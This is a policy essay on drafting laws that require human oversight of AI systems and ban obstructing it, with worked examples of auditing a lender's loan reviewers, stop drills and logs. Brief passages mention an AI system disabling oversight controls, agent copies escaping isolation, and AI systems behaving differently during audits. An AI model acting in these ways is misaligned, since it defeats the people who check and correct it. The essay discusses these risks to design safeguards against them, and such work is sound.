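At six minutes per file, a reviewer can decide 70 files in seven hours, so 400 files would take six reviewers instead of one. The lender will object to the cost, and the objection is fair if some files need less time. Perhaps 250 of the 400 applicants fall below a fixed minimum income, which takes 30 seconds to confirm, and only the other 150 need the full six minutes. The work then takes 1,025 minutes, or about 17 hours, and three reviewers can do it. The law should allow this smaller staff, provided that the lender measures the review time for each kind of file separately.

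An average review time can mislead. A reviewer who averages 72 seconds per file might spend 20 seconds on each of 350 files and more than seven minutes on each of the other 50. She may have picked out the 50 hardest cases, or she may have read carefully until mid-afternoon and clicked through the rest. Distinguishing between the two requires a record of the time she spent on each file and the order in which she reviewed them.

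A minimum time per file is easy to game, because the lender can lock the "confirm" button for six minutes while the reviewer does something else. A cap on files per day is harder to evade. But if the cap depends on the lender's own measurements, the lender could time its fastest reviewers on its easiest files, so the clause should require the reviewers and files to be selected at random.

The reviewer's authority is easier to specify. The requirement could allow her to approve loans up to a stated amount without a second signature, and prohibit the lender from linking her pay to how often she agrees with the system. But it could hardly prevent a manager from showing disapproval each time she overrules the system.

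### Records and changes

A post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. It asks whether her hospital could show, six months later, what she saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and whether she was able to intervene at that moment. The post argues that many organisations can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can show the circumstances. It gives no figures, though the Uber drivers' case suggests that the problem is real.

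The lender's record should therefore include the recommendation, the model version, the information on the reviewer's screen, when she opened and decided the file, her decision and her reasons. Many companies would ask for reasons only when she disagrees with the system. That makes agreeing easier, so the rule should require reasons for both agreements and disagreements, or for a sample of both. Even then, some reviewers will paste the same sentence into every file.

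A drawback of such detailed records is that they also let managers watch their staff minute by minute. The law could restrict use of the records to checking oversight. It should also require a copy that neither the lending department nor the software vendor can edit.

The last drafting choice is how to handle changes to a registered mechanism. The rule could require the lender to get written approval from someone outside the lending department, with a reason, a replacement and an end date, so that an unapproved change would stand out. Only changes that could reduce what people can see, reverse or stop should need approval. If every update needed it, the approver would soon be signing 40 forms a day without reading them, and the lender would have recreated its original problem. The lender would log the other changes, and an auditor could check a sample to see whether engineers had classified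 them honestly.

### Two versions of the oversight duty

The clauses below are illustrations and come from no existing law. A weak version of the duty might read:

> *Illustration, weak clause.* The lender shall ensure appropriate and effective human oversight of its AI system.

A better version would divide the duty up:

> *Illustration of a better clause*
>
> 1. The lender shall keep a register of the mechanisms that let staff see, reverse or stop the system's recommendations, and of the roles entitled to use them. The register shall include at least the file screen, the reversal control, the pause control, any alerts and the decision log.
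> 2. Before the lender sends a refusal, a reviewer shall open the file and decide the application. Without anyone else's consent, she may approve it up to the amount stated in the register, refuse it or request more information.
> 3. The lender shall not give a reviewer more files in a day than she can decide in her scheduled review time. Each year, for each kind of file, the lender shall measure the average time that randomly chosen reviewers take on randomly chosen files when working without a time limit, and shall calculate the daily number from that average.
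> 4. Within five minutes of the duty manager's instruction to pause, the system shall stop issuing recommendations and the lender shall stop sending refusals that rely on them. Staff shall decide each waiting application within ten working days.
> 5. For each application, the lender shall record the recommendation, the model version, the information on the reviewer's screen, the times she opened and decided the file, her decision and her reasons. The lender shall keep the record for two years.
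> 6. The lender shall not remove or weaken a registered mechanism until an officer outside the lending department has approved the change in writing, unless an exception to the ban on obstruction applies.

Under the weak clause, the lender could produce a training certificate and a photograph of the override button, and the argument about whether 72 seconds is enough to review a file would continue. Under paragraph 3 of the better clause, the auditor would ask for the measurements. If the measured review time is six minutes per file and the lender assigns each reviewer 400 files a day, the lender has broken the rule, whether or not any reviewer has missed an error.

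Paragraph 4 would also force the lender to plan for a pause. The lender can make only 700 manual decisions a day, so applications that arrived more than about two days into a pause would miss the ten-day deadline. To avoid this, it would need to have extra staff or a simpler fallback procedure in place before it had to stop the model.

Even under the better clause, the lender and the auditor may disagree about which files are of the same kind, and reviewers who know that someone is timing them may work more slowly than usual. A lender could also comply with all six paragraphs while its reviewers missed most of the model's mistakes, and only a test of the reviewers' decisions would reveal this.

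### Two versions of the ban

Vietnam's ban names three kinds of conduct but doesn't mention intent or exceptions. A drafter who copied only its general idea might write:

> *Illustration, weak clause.* No person shall obstruct, weaken or interfere with human oversight of an AI system.

An engineer who disconnected the lender's pause control for ten minutes to replace a faulty part could not be sure beforehand whether doing so would break this rule.

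> **Illustration of a better clause**
>
> 1. A person must not knowingly or recklessly:
>    - (a) disable, disconnect or bypass a registered mechanism, or alter it so that it no longer works;
>    - (b) falsify, delete or conceal a record that the oversight duty requires; or
>    - (c) threaten, penalise or deceive anyone to prevent them from using a registered mechanism.
> 2. A company is liable to a civil fine if its employee, contractor or AI system does anything described in paragraph 1(a) or (b), even if the act was not knowing or reckless, and the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.
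> 3. Paragraphs 1 and 2 do not apply to:
>    - (a) maintenance that the responsible officer approved in advance for a stated period, if staff can still stop the system by other means or have already paused it;
>    - (b) an urgent security fix by someone who reasonably believes that delay would cause serious harm, does no more than necessary, tells the duty manager at once, records the fix within 24 hours and restores or replaces the mechanism as soon as practicable;
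>    - (c) good-faith research, under a plan recorded beforehand, on an isolated copy that makes no decisions about real people; or
>    - (d) a refusal to carry out an instruction that the person reasonably believes to be unlawful. This exception does not allow anyone to prevent another person from using a registered mechanism.

**Conduct.** The words "so that it no longer works" are deliberately narrower than "make ineffective", because a prosecutor could argue that a quota of 400 files a day makes the reversal control ineffective. Under the narrower wording, the quota breaches only the oversight duty, unless the manager also threatens, penalises or deceives her reviewers.

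The state of mind required for liability depends on who faces the penalty. An individual should be liable only if she knew what she was doing or consciously took an unreasonable risk. A technician who accidentally removes the reviewers' permission to reverse refusals, with no reason to expect that result, is not liable under paragraph 1. The lender may still have to pay under paragraph 2 if it had no procedure for checking permissions. A rule that fined the lender no matter how careful it had been would be easier to enforce, but it would discourage reporting.

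Paragraph 1 binds everyone, including outsiders and the vendor's contractors. Paragraph 2 also covers an AI system that disables a mechanism, but the lender and the regulator may disagree about what "reasonable care" requires. The regulator could reduce this disagreement by listing a few precautions that always apply, such as denying an AI agent permission to change its own monitor.

Each exception could be abused. Maintenance can go on for months, so the approval must state a period. A company might describe any inconvenient control as a security hole, so the exception for urgent fixes requires immediate notice and a record. In a criminal case, the accused could point to that record, and the prosecutor would then have to prove that the exception did not apply.

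Research is the most difficult case, because a copy may be less isolated than its developers believe, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July. The exception should therefore protect researchers from the ban on obstruction but leave the company liable under other laws if the copy escapes and does damage.

The exception for unlawful instructions would protect a reviewer who disobeys her manager's instruction to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood, and an engineer who declines to delete the decision log, though both would need employment law to keep their jobs. But if the engineer believes that an order to pause the model is unlawful, he may only decline to carry it out himself, and may not lock the duty manager out of the control.

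### What technical standards offer

Legislators could leave much of this detail to standards bodies. EU law presumes that a company following a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption would help the lender and its software vendor, but the standard on human oversight is not ready.

The draft standard on human oversight also has a new number, prEN 18229-3. In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it, so that Part 1 deals only with logging, as the title of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and Part 3 deals with human oversight. The German standards body DIN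 published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on many of the choices above, including the reaction timeframe, overload, reversing outputs and moving to a safe state. It also lists a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and one on testing for automation bias, which Article 14 mentions only as something overseers should be aware of. If the final text sets measurable limits under these headings, the lender's auditor will be able to check much more.

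Drafts can change a good deal at this stage. ETUC reports that the companion draft on quality management failed its first vote in January after receiving 1,288 comments. It had become a published standard by July, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

The international specification on controllability is complete and offers definitions and an outline for testing controls. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends it to people's monitoring and control of AI systems. Because this document provides guidance, an auditor could use it when judging a company but would find it harder to fail the company for departing from it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) named ISO/IEC 42105 and the European framework as the standards that would guide compliance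 testing. More than a year later, companies are still waiting for both.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of AI systems | Published in April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft; comments closed in February 2026; still in development in July |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, for the AI Act | Draft; comments closed on 7 October 2026 |
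| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, for the AI Act | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft in June 2026 |

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the two logging documents are meant to work together. They could eventually replace most of paragraph 5 of the better oversight clause.

Leaving everything to standards bodies has drawbacks. ETUC note that the bodies' projects are confidential while in progress, and DIN charge at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. In an inquiry into how these standards are developed, the European Ombudsman quoted the Commission's position that the drafting committee's minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public". The Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with its own "common specifications".

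A committee of engineers is qualified to decide how to measure a pause control's delay. But a legislature should decide, in public, whether a wrongly refused loan counts as harm and whether a reviewer may override her employer's software, because those questions concern people's rights.

### Fixed numbers or open terms

If the law capped reviewers at 70 files a day, the lender would know what to do and an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon. But the lender might get around the cap by counting a couple's two applications as one file. The cap would also suit some lenders badly, since a mortgage can take an hour to review and a small credit line two minutes. It would also need updating as tools improved. If a better screen cut careful review from six minutes to three, the right cap would double to 140, and the old one would make lenders waste half their reviewers' time.

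Open terms adapt to all of this, but companies have to guess what they mean. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, finds the AI Act unclear about the particular duties of companies that use AI systems. A cautious lender may hire six reviewers while its competitor keeps one. Neither learns who was right until a court decides, perhaps years later, and in the meantime the lender with fewer reviewers has lower costs.

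The better clause is meant to avoid the choice by setting a measurement method and basing the number on the results. This suits anything that varies between companies, such as review time. A fixed number is better for things that vary little, such as how long to keep a log or how soon to report an emergency fix. Setting those numbers doesn't require a study, and a somewhat arbitrary figure does little harm.

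Measurement costs money, though, and a small credit union may not be able to afford it. A regulator could publish a default, say 80 small-loan files per reviewer per day, and revise it every two years. A lender that stayed below the default would be presumed to give reviewers enough time, unless the regulator had evidence that it didn't. A lender that exceeded the default would have to produce its own measurements. The lender with 250 simple files could still use three reviewers, at about 133 files each, by showing how long each kind of file takes. The lender with one reviewer and 400 files would have to show that a reviewer can read a loan application properly in 72 seconds.

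## How could an auditor test whether oversight works and is not obstructed?

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a declaration that human oversight exists does not prove that anyone exercises it. An auditor therefore has to test the lender's reviewers and controls as well as read its documents. A sensible order is to identify what oversight the lender claims to have, test it, and then look for signs that someone has interfered with it.

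### Listing the mechanisms

The auditor begins with the lender's register of oversight mechanisms but shouldn't rely on it alone. He can make a second list from the software's settings and a third by asking staff how they would notice and stop a fault. If reviewers depend on a weekly spreadsheet of refusal rates that nobody registered, a ban covering only registered mechanisms does not protect the spreadsheet.

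The auditor also lists the people responsible for oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template with three oversight roles. In its hiring example, a hiring manager judges whether the AI system's evaluation is suitable for each applicant, a technician checks the system's overall performance, and compliance officers examine reported fairness problems. At the lender, the auditor might find ten people judging evaluations of individual applicants and nobody checking the system's overall performance.

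This step gives him a baseline for later audits. It cannot show that any of the controls work.

### Confirming the staff's authority

An auditor can check a reviewer's authority by asking her to approve two test loans, one just below her limit and one just above it. This test shows what the software allows, but her manager may allow less. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

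*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a reviewer's authority as including the freedom to overrule the model without harming their career when an employer measures staff by their output. The auditor can compare the bonuses and appraisals of reviewers who often overrule the model with those of reviewers who rarely do, and interview staff without their managers present. With only ten reviewers, a difference in bonuses could easily be due to chance. Frightened employees may also hide problems from the auditor.

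### Observing the work

An auditor can watch reviewers for a day to see whether they open the applicant's documents and what they do when information is missing. This can also reveal unwritten rules, such as asking a team leader before reversing a refusal. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist that suits this step, although it concerns hiring. Its questions include how overseers learn that a case may need an override, and whether they can correct outputs in cases other than a few predefined exceptions.

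People tend to work more carefully when an auditor is sitting beside them. A reviewer who normally spends 72 seconds on a file might spend three minutes, and finish 160 files in eight hours instead of 400. The auditor should compare the pace he sees with timestamps from the previous month. If they differ a lot, he has only learned how reviewers work when they have more time than usual.

### Planting known errors

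The most direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the auditor knows are wrong. Airport security already uses this method. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them.

At the lender, the auditor could select old applications that two experienced loan officers independently agree the lender should have approved. The auditor would then change the identifying details and make the system recommend refusal. If each of the ten reviewers receives one such file a day for ten days, there will be 100 planted errors among 40,000 files. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. The auditor must keep the planted files out of the lender's real accounts and mailings.

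Suppose the reviewers catch 38 of the 100. The best estimate is that they catch 38% of errors like these, but another 100 files would probably give a different result. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 48%. If auditors repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Even at the top of the 29% to 48% range, the reviewers would miss more than half of such errors.

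A hundred files are enough for that conclusion but too few for more precise ones. With 400 planted errors and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 43%. If the lender retrained its staff and they then caught 50 of another 100, the true change could be between a 2-point decline and a 26-point improvement, so the lender could not claim that the training had worked. Results for individuals are even less certain. A reviewer who catches four of her ten planted errors might have a true rate between 17% and 69%, a range too wide to justify disciplining her.

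These calculations treat each result as independent. If a few reviewers do much better than the rest, the calculations will predict new staff's performance less reliably.

The auditor also needs to know how often reviewers reverse sound recommendations, because a reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all 100 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

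The score doesn't show why reviewers missed 62 files. To find out, the auditor could give them another 100 planted errors with six minutes for every file. If they then catch 80, the workload is probably the main cause. If they still catch about 40, the auditor should look at the screen, the training and the reviewers' willingness to disagree with the model.

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. A model that slightly underestimates the income of every self-employed applicant might never produce a file that looks wrong by itself, so only someone comparing results across many applicants would notice the error.

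### Running stop drills

The lender's pause control has to take effect within five minutes. In an unannounced drill, the auditor asks the duty manager to pause the system and measures how long the recommendations and refusal letters take to stop. The auditor should take these times from the model's activity and the mail server, because a control panel can display "paused" while the model is still running.

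Suppose 60 drills all succeed. If the control really failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 5%, but can't rule out 3%, because a control with that failure rate would still pass all 60 about one time in six.

If all *n* drills succeed, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

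| Successful drills, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 drills without a failure, or more than a year at one per working day. If one drill fails, the total rises to about 473. A lender using a model for small loans might reasonably settle for 60 drills if it has a second way to stop the model, but the operator of a power substation should not.

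The drills must also resemble real emergencies. Sixty drills on one quiet afternoon reveal little about whether the system could be stopped on a busy Monday when the manager is away and the network is slow. Because each drill begins with the auditor's instruction, it does not test whether the manager would recognise a real fault and decide to stop the system.

### Checking the logs

The auditor needs a second source to check whether a log is complete. If the model's server counted 80,000 recommendations in a month and the decision log has 79,500 entries, 500 are missing.

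To check the log for alterations, the auditor can use a common technique in which software adds to each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches. A person with enough access might recalculate the codes, so the auditor should also compare the log with the lender's protected copy.

These checks cannot reveal an event that neither source recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. They also depend on the lender having kept records at the time, because an explanation it writes after the auditor arrives is a poor substitute. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticizes the FRONTIER Act on this point, arguing that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification.

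### Reviewing changes to the controls

The auditor then compares the current settings with those from the last audit and looks for differences that the change records do not explain. Suppose the lender made 900 changes in a year and treated 40 as serious enough to need outside approval. The auditor examines a random sample of 60 from the other 860 and finds them all harmless. By the same calculation as for the drills, about 40 of the 860 could still have weakened a control. He should therefore also examine every change to permissions, alert thresholds and logging, where a single bad change could do the most damage.

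A later change can make the auditor's findings obsolete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that conclusions about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the lender introduced a new review screen, the auditor would need to run a new planted-error test, but the results of the stop drills might still hold.

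### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

A low override rate can have different causes, as the example of the three benefits offices showed. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. An auditor cannot tell from that figure alone whether the officers were right to follow them.

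Suppose the lender's reviewers reverse 40 of the 4,000 refusals the model recommends each day. The override rate is 1% whether the model made 40 mistakes and the reviewers found them all, or it made 400 and they missed nine out of ten.

The planted errors help the auditor estimate which is closer to the truth. If reviewers catch 38% of mistakes, 40 correct reversals imply about 105 mistakes a day (40 ÷ 0.38), which leaves about 65 applicants a day wrongly refused. The two ends of the confidence interval give a range of about 43 to 98 wrongly refused applicants. The estimate assumes that all 40 reversals were right and that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

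### Signs of weak oversight and signs of obstruction

A 38% catch rate shows that oversight is weak, but not that anyone obstructed it. To find obstruction, the auditor has to look for something a person did to a control, a record or a reviewer. The same finding can be evidence of weak oversight or of obstruction, depending on the details.

| Finding | Suggests weak oversight or an ordinary fault | Suggests obstruction |
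|---|---|---|
| 500 log entries are missing | They all fall within one hour, when the server was down | They are scattered over the month and mostly concern applicants who complained |
| Alerts were off just before an inspection | The vendor had scheduled an update and recorded it | Someone turned them off on learning the inspection date and gave no reason |
| Reviewers rarely reverse the model | They have 72 seconds per file | Those who reversed it lost bonuses or shifts |
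| The pause control failed | A software update introduced a bug | Someone rerouted the command and recorded the last drill as a success |

Timing alone can mislead. Suppose the lender turns its alerts off for maintenance on 12 randomly chosen days of each 250-day working year. The chance that at least one of those days falls in the two days before an annual inspection is about 9%, so a single coincidence is weak evidence of obstruction. The chance of this happening before three inspections in a row is less than one in a thousand. But a manager might innocently produce the same pattern by scheduling maintenance before each inspection so that everything works on the day.

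Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows that pressure from managers can be hard to classify. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without reviewing them properly, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Like the lender's quota, these targets are evidence of weak oversight, unless managers set them to stop staff from checking, in which case they are evidence of obstruction.

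### Proving intent

If the law punishes only knowing or reckless conduct, an investigator must establish who made the change and what that person knew. A login identifies an account, which several people may share. Shift records and building access data can narrow down who was using it.

Messages are the most direct evidence of knowledge, especially a warning that the change would stop reviewers from reversing refusals. Conduct can also be evidence. An engineer who bypassed the approval procedure, invented a reason for the change and restored the control after the inspector left would find it hard to claim that the change was a mistake.

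The investigator can rely on missing safeguards to fine a company for failing to take reasonable care. For example, the company may have let one technician change permissions without anyone checking.

The auditor should not try to settle these questions alone. If he suspects obstruction, he should first secure copies of the logs and settings, because a warning could prompt someone to delete them. He should then pass the matter to the regulator if the law or his contract allows it, or otherwise to directors who had no part in the conduct.

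### When a complete log cannot answer the legal question

Even a complete and unaltered log may lack the fact a court needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can satisfy a logging duty and still fail to support a legal finding on a yes-or-no question about a particular event, such as whether a person was able to intervene before an AI agent acted.

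Janssen argues that an auditor can answer such a question from a record only if the record classifies events in terms that match the legal category, for example by marking data as protected. The record must also capture the relationship on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over an action when it happened.

Suppose an agent sends a payment at 10:15, and the log records the action, the time and that the system permitted it. A person could have stopped the payment only if someone with the authority to do so had enough time, which an auditor cannot determine from this log alone. The company would also need to record who held that authority and how long the payment waited before it went out.

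In another of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential information about a deal and a second sends messages to a trading desk. Each agent has permission for what it does. Any violation would lie in information passing from the first to the second, which a list of separately permitted actions does not show.

The lender could have the same problem even with detailed records. Suppose it logs when a reviewer opened a file, what her screen displayed and what she decided, but not whether her account could approve the loan at that moment. If a technician removed that permission on Monday and restored it on Friday, the log might contain four days of refusals that look normal. The lender should keep a dated history of permissions with its decision log.

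Janssen does not claim that the EU's AI Act requires any particular format, or that a record with both features is enough. Someone could still have entered false information, and the codes that protect a log from tampering would not reveal it, because they show only that nobody changed the entries afterward.

Janssen acknowledges that the criterion adds little if companies already record authority and timing. Janssen has designed an experiment to test it but has not yet reported results. Three groups of experts would answer the same questions from progressively richer records. Courts can also use other evidence. A staff rota, a list of permissions and a reviewer's testimony might together prove that she could have intervened. The argument is strongest for agents that act quickly with nobody watching, because the log may be the only evidence.

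### Who audits, and with what access

The AI Act does not clearly require an outsider to test the lender's reviewers in this way. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. According to Buscemi and colleagues, the provider does this assessment itself under Annex VI, while under Annex VII it is done by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state.

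Credit scoring and hiring systems use the internal procedure, in which the provider assesses its own product. The provider can see everything but has little reason to look for problems. Some biometric systems need a notified body, mainly when the provider has not fully applied the relevant standards. Either way, the assessment covers the provider's system, so it would not reveal that a lender later gave each reviewer 400 files a day. Until the Act's duties on these systems begin, Bauer expects that contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human backup is real.

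The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring two kinds of outside assessor into the companies that develop the most capable models. An annual compliance auditor would check whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass this audit easily. A licensed verification organisation would assess the harder question of whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate.

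| | EU conformity assessment | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act verification organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Often the provider itself; sometimes a notified body | An outside auditor | An outside organisation with a federal licence |
| When | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
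| Access | Full for the provider; documents, and data or models where necessary, for a notified body | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, with an express right to unredacted records |
| Payment | The provider bears the cost | The developer pays, but not according to the results | No express rule; regulations must cover conflicts of interest and funding |
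| Limits on access | No outside report if the provider assesses itself | The report must describe the methods and the information reviewed | The report must describe any material limit |
| False statements | Fines for misleading notified bodies or authorities | No specific ban on lying to the auditor | The organisation may not knowingly misrepresent or omit material facts; the developer may not do so in its reply to officials |

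Several rules help the verification organisation detect obstruction. It must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings first. Its lead assessor must sign a statement that the report omits nothing material. If the organisation finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must send a new report within seven days. Officials can order an extra assessment to check whether the findings are reproducible.

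The bill's ban on false statements by developers covers the reports they publish when releasing a model, but not what they tell the compliance auditor. Withholding records from the auditor would breach the duty to give access, and lying might too. A direct ban on lying to the compliance auditor, like the one protecting auditors of company accounts, would be clearer.

### How much an audit can uncover

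Access and time determine whether an auditor could detect deliberate obstruction. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers:

- At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing a system and largely trust what the company tells them. They can find obvious dangers and basic failures, but not intentional concealment.
- At the second, they spend months gathering their own evidence. They can detect careless practices and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine, but not a long-running cover-up.
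- At the third, they have years of continuous access and can examine anything in the company. They should catch most concealment.
- At the fourth, which resembles the verification of arms treaties, they could detect deliberate deception by a company with large resources.

The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the others. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but the paper openly describes what cheap audits miss.

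If they are right, a determined frontier developer could probably hide obstruction from any audit available when they wrote. The lender is much easier to audit, because an auditor could copy its entire decision log for a month and compare every entry with a second source.

### Payment and capture

Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the results, its chance of being rehired the next year might. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and urgent work on payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

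Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That rule is hard to apply to auditors of frontier developers because there are so few developers. A firm that audits only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%.

The FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether verification organisations are independent of the AI industry. The Act would also shield these organisations from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This may attract assessors who could not otherwise get insurance, but it removes one reason to be careful. The threat of losing their licence would partly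 make up for that. Officials would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that sincerely wants audits may still prefer a lenient auditor, so the rules for choosing and paying auditors matter more than the endorsement.

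### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Auditors may need to see valuable model weights or customers' loan files, so companies can reasonably require them to work on site, use monitored computers or sign confidentiality agreements. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers restrict a compliance auditor's note-taking and copying, which could leave the auditor unable to document a violation. To prevent this, auditors could keep their notes on site in a sealed file that the developer cannot read or alter.

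Audits should protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's tests, since a company that knows the questions can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop auditors from taking secrets and stop the company from watching the tests.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, one proposal would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. That is fair for an audit opinion, because the company is asking others to trust claims it will not let anyone check. The inference should not be enough to prove obstruction, since the company may have misunderstood its duties or believed that privacy law forbade disclosure.

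Employees may know things that no sample of files would reveal, such as a manager's spoken instruction to stop reversing refusals. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel is for reporting critical safety incidents, so it would not cover many cases of obstruction. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no protection against retaliation in any of the bill's nine sections.

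At the lender, the auditor could give current and former reviewers a private way to contact him. A tip might be mistaken or malicious, so he should use it to decide which records to examine, and base his findings on those records.

### Systems that behave differently under test

An AI system might behave differently during an audit, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. This could happen even if nobody intended it, because test cases often differ from ordinary ones in ways the system can detect. The auditor can make the tests resemble normal work, run them without notice and confirm that the tested version is the one in use. The auditor should also compare the results with records of ordinary operation. These precautions don't guarantee that the system behaves the same way outside tests, so a good result deserves less weight if the auditor has no independent record of ordinary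 use.
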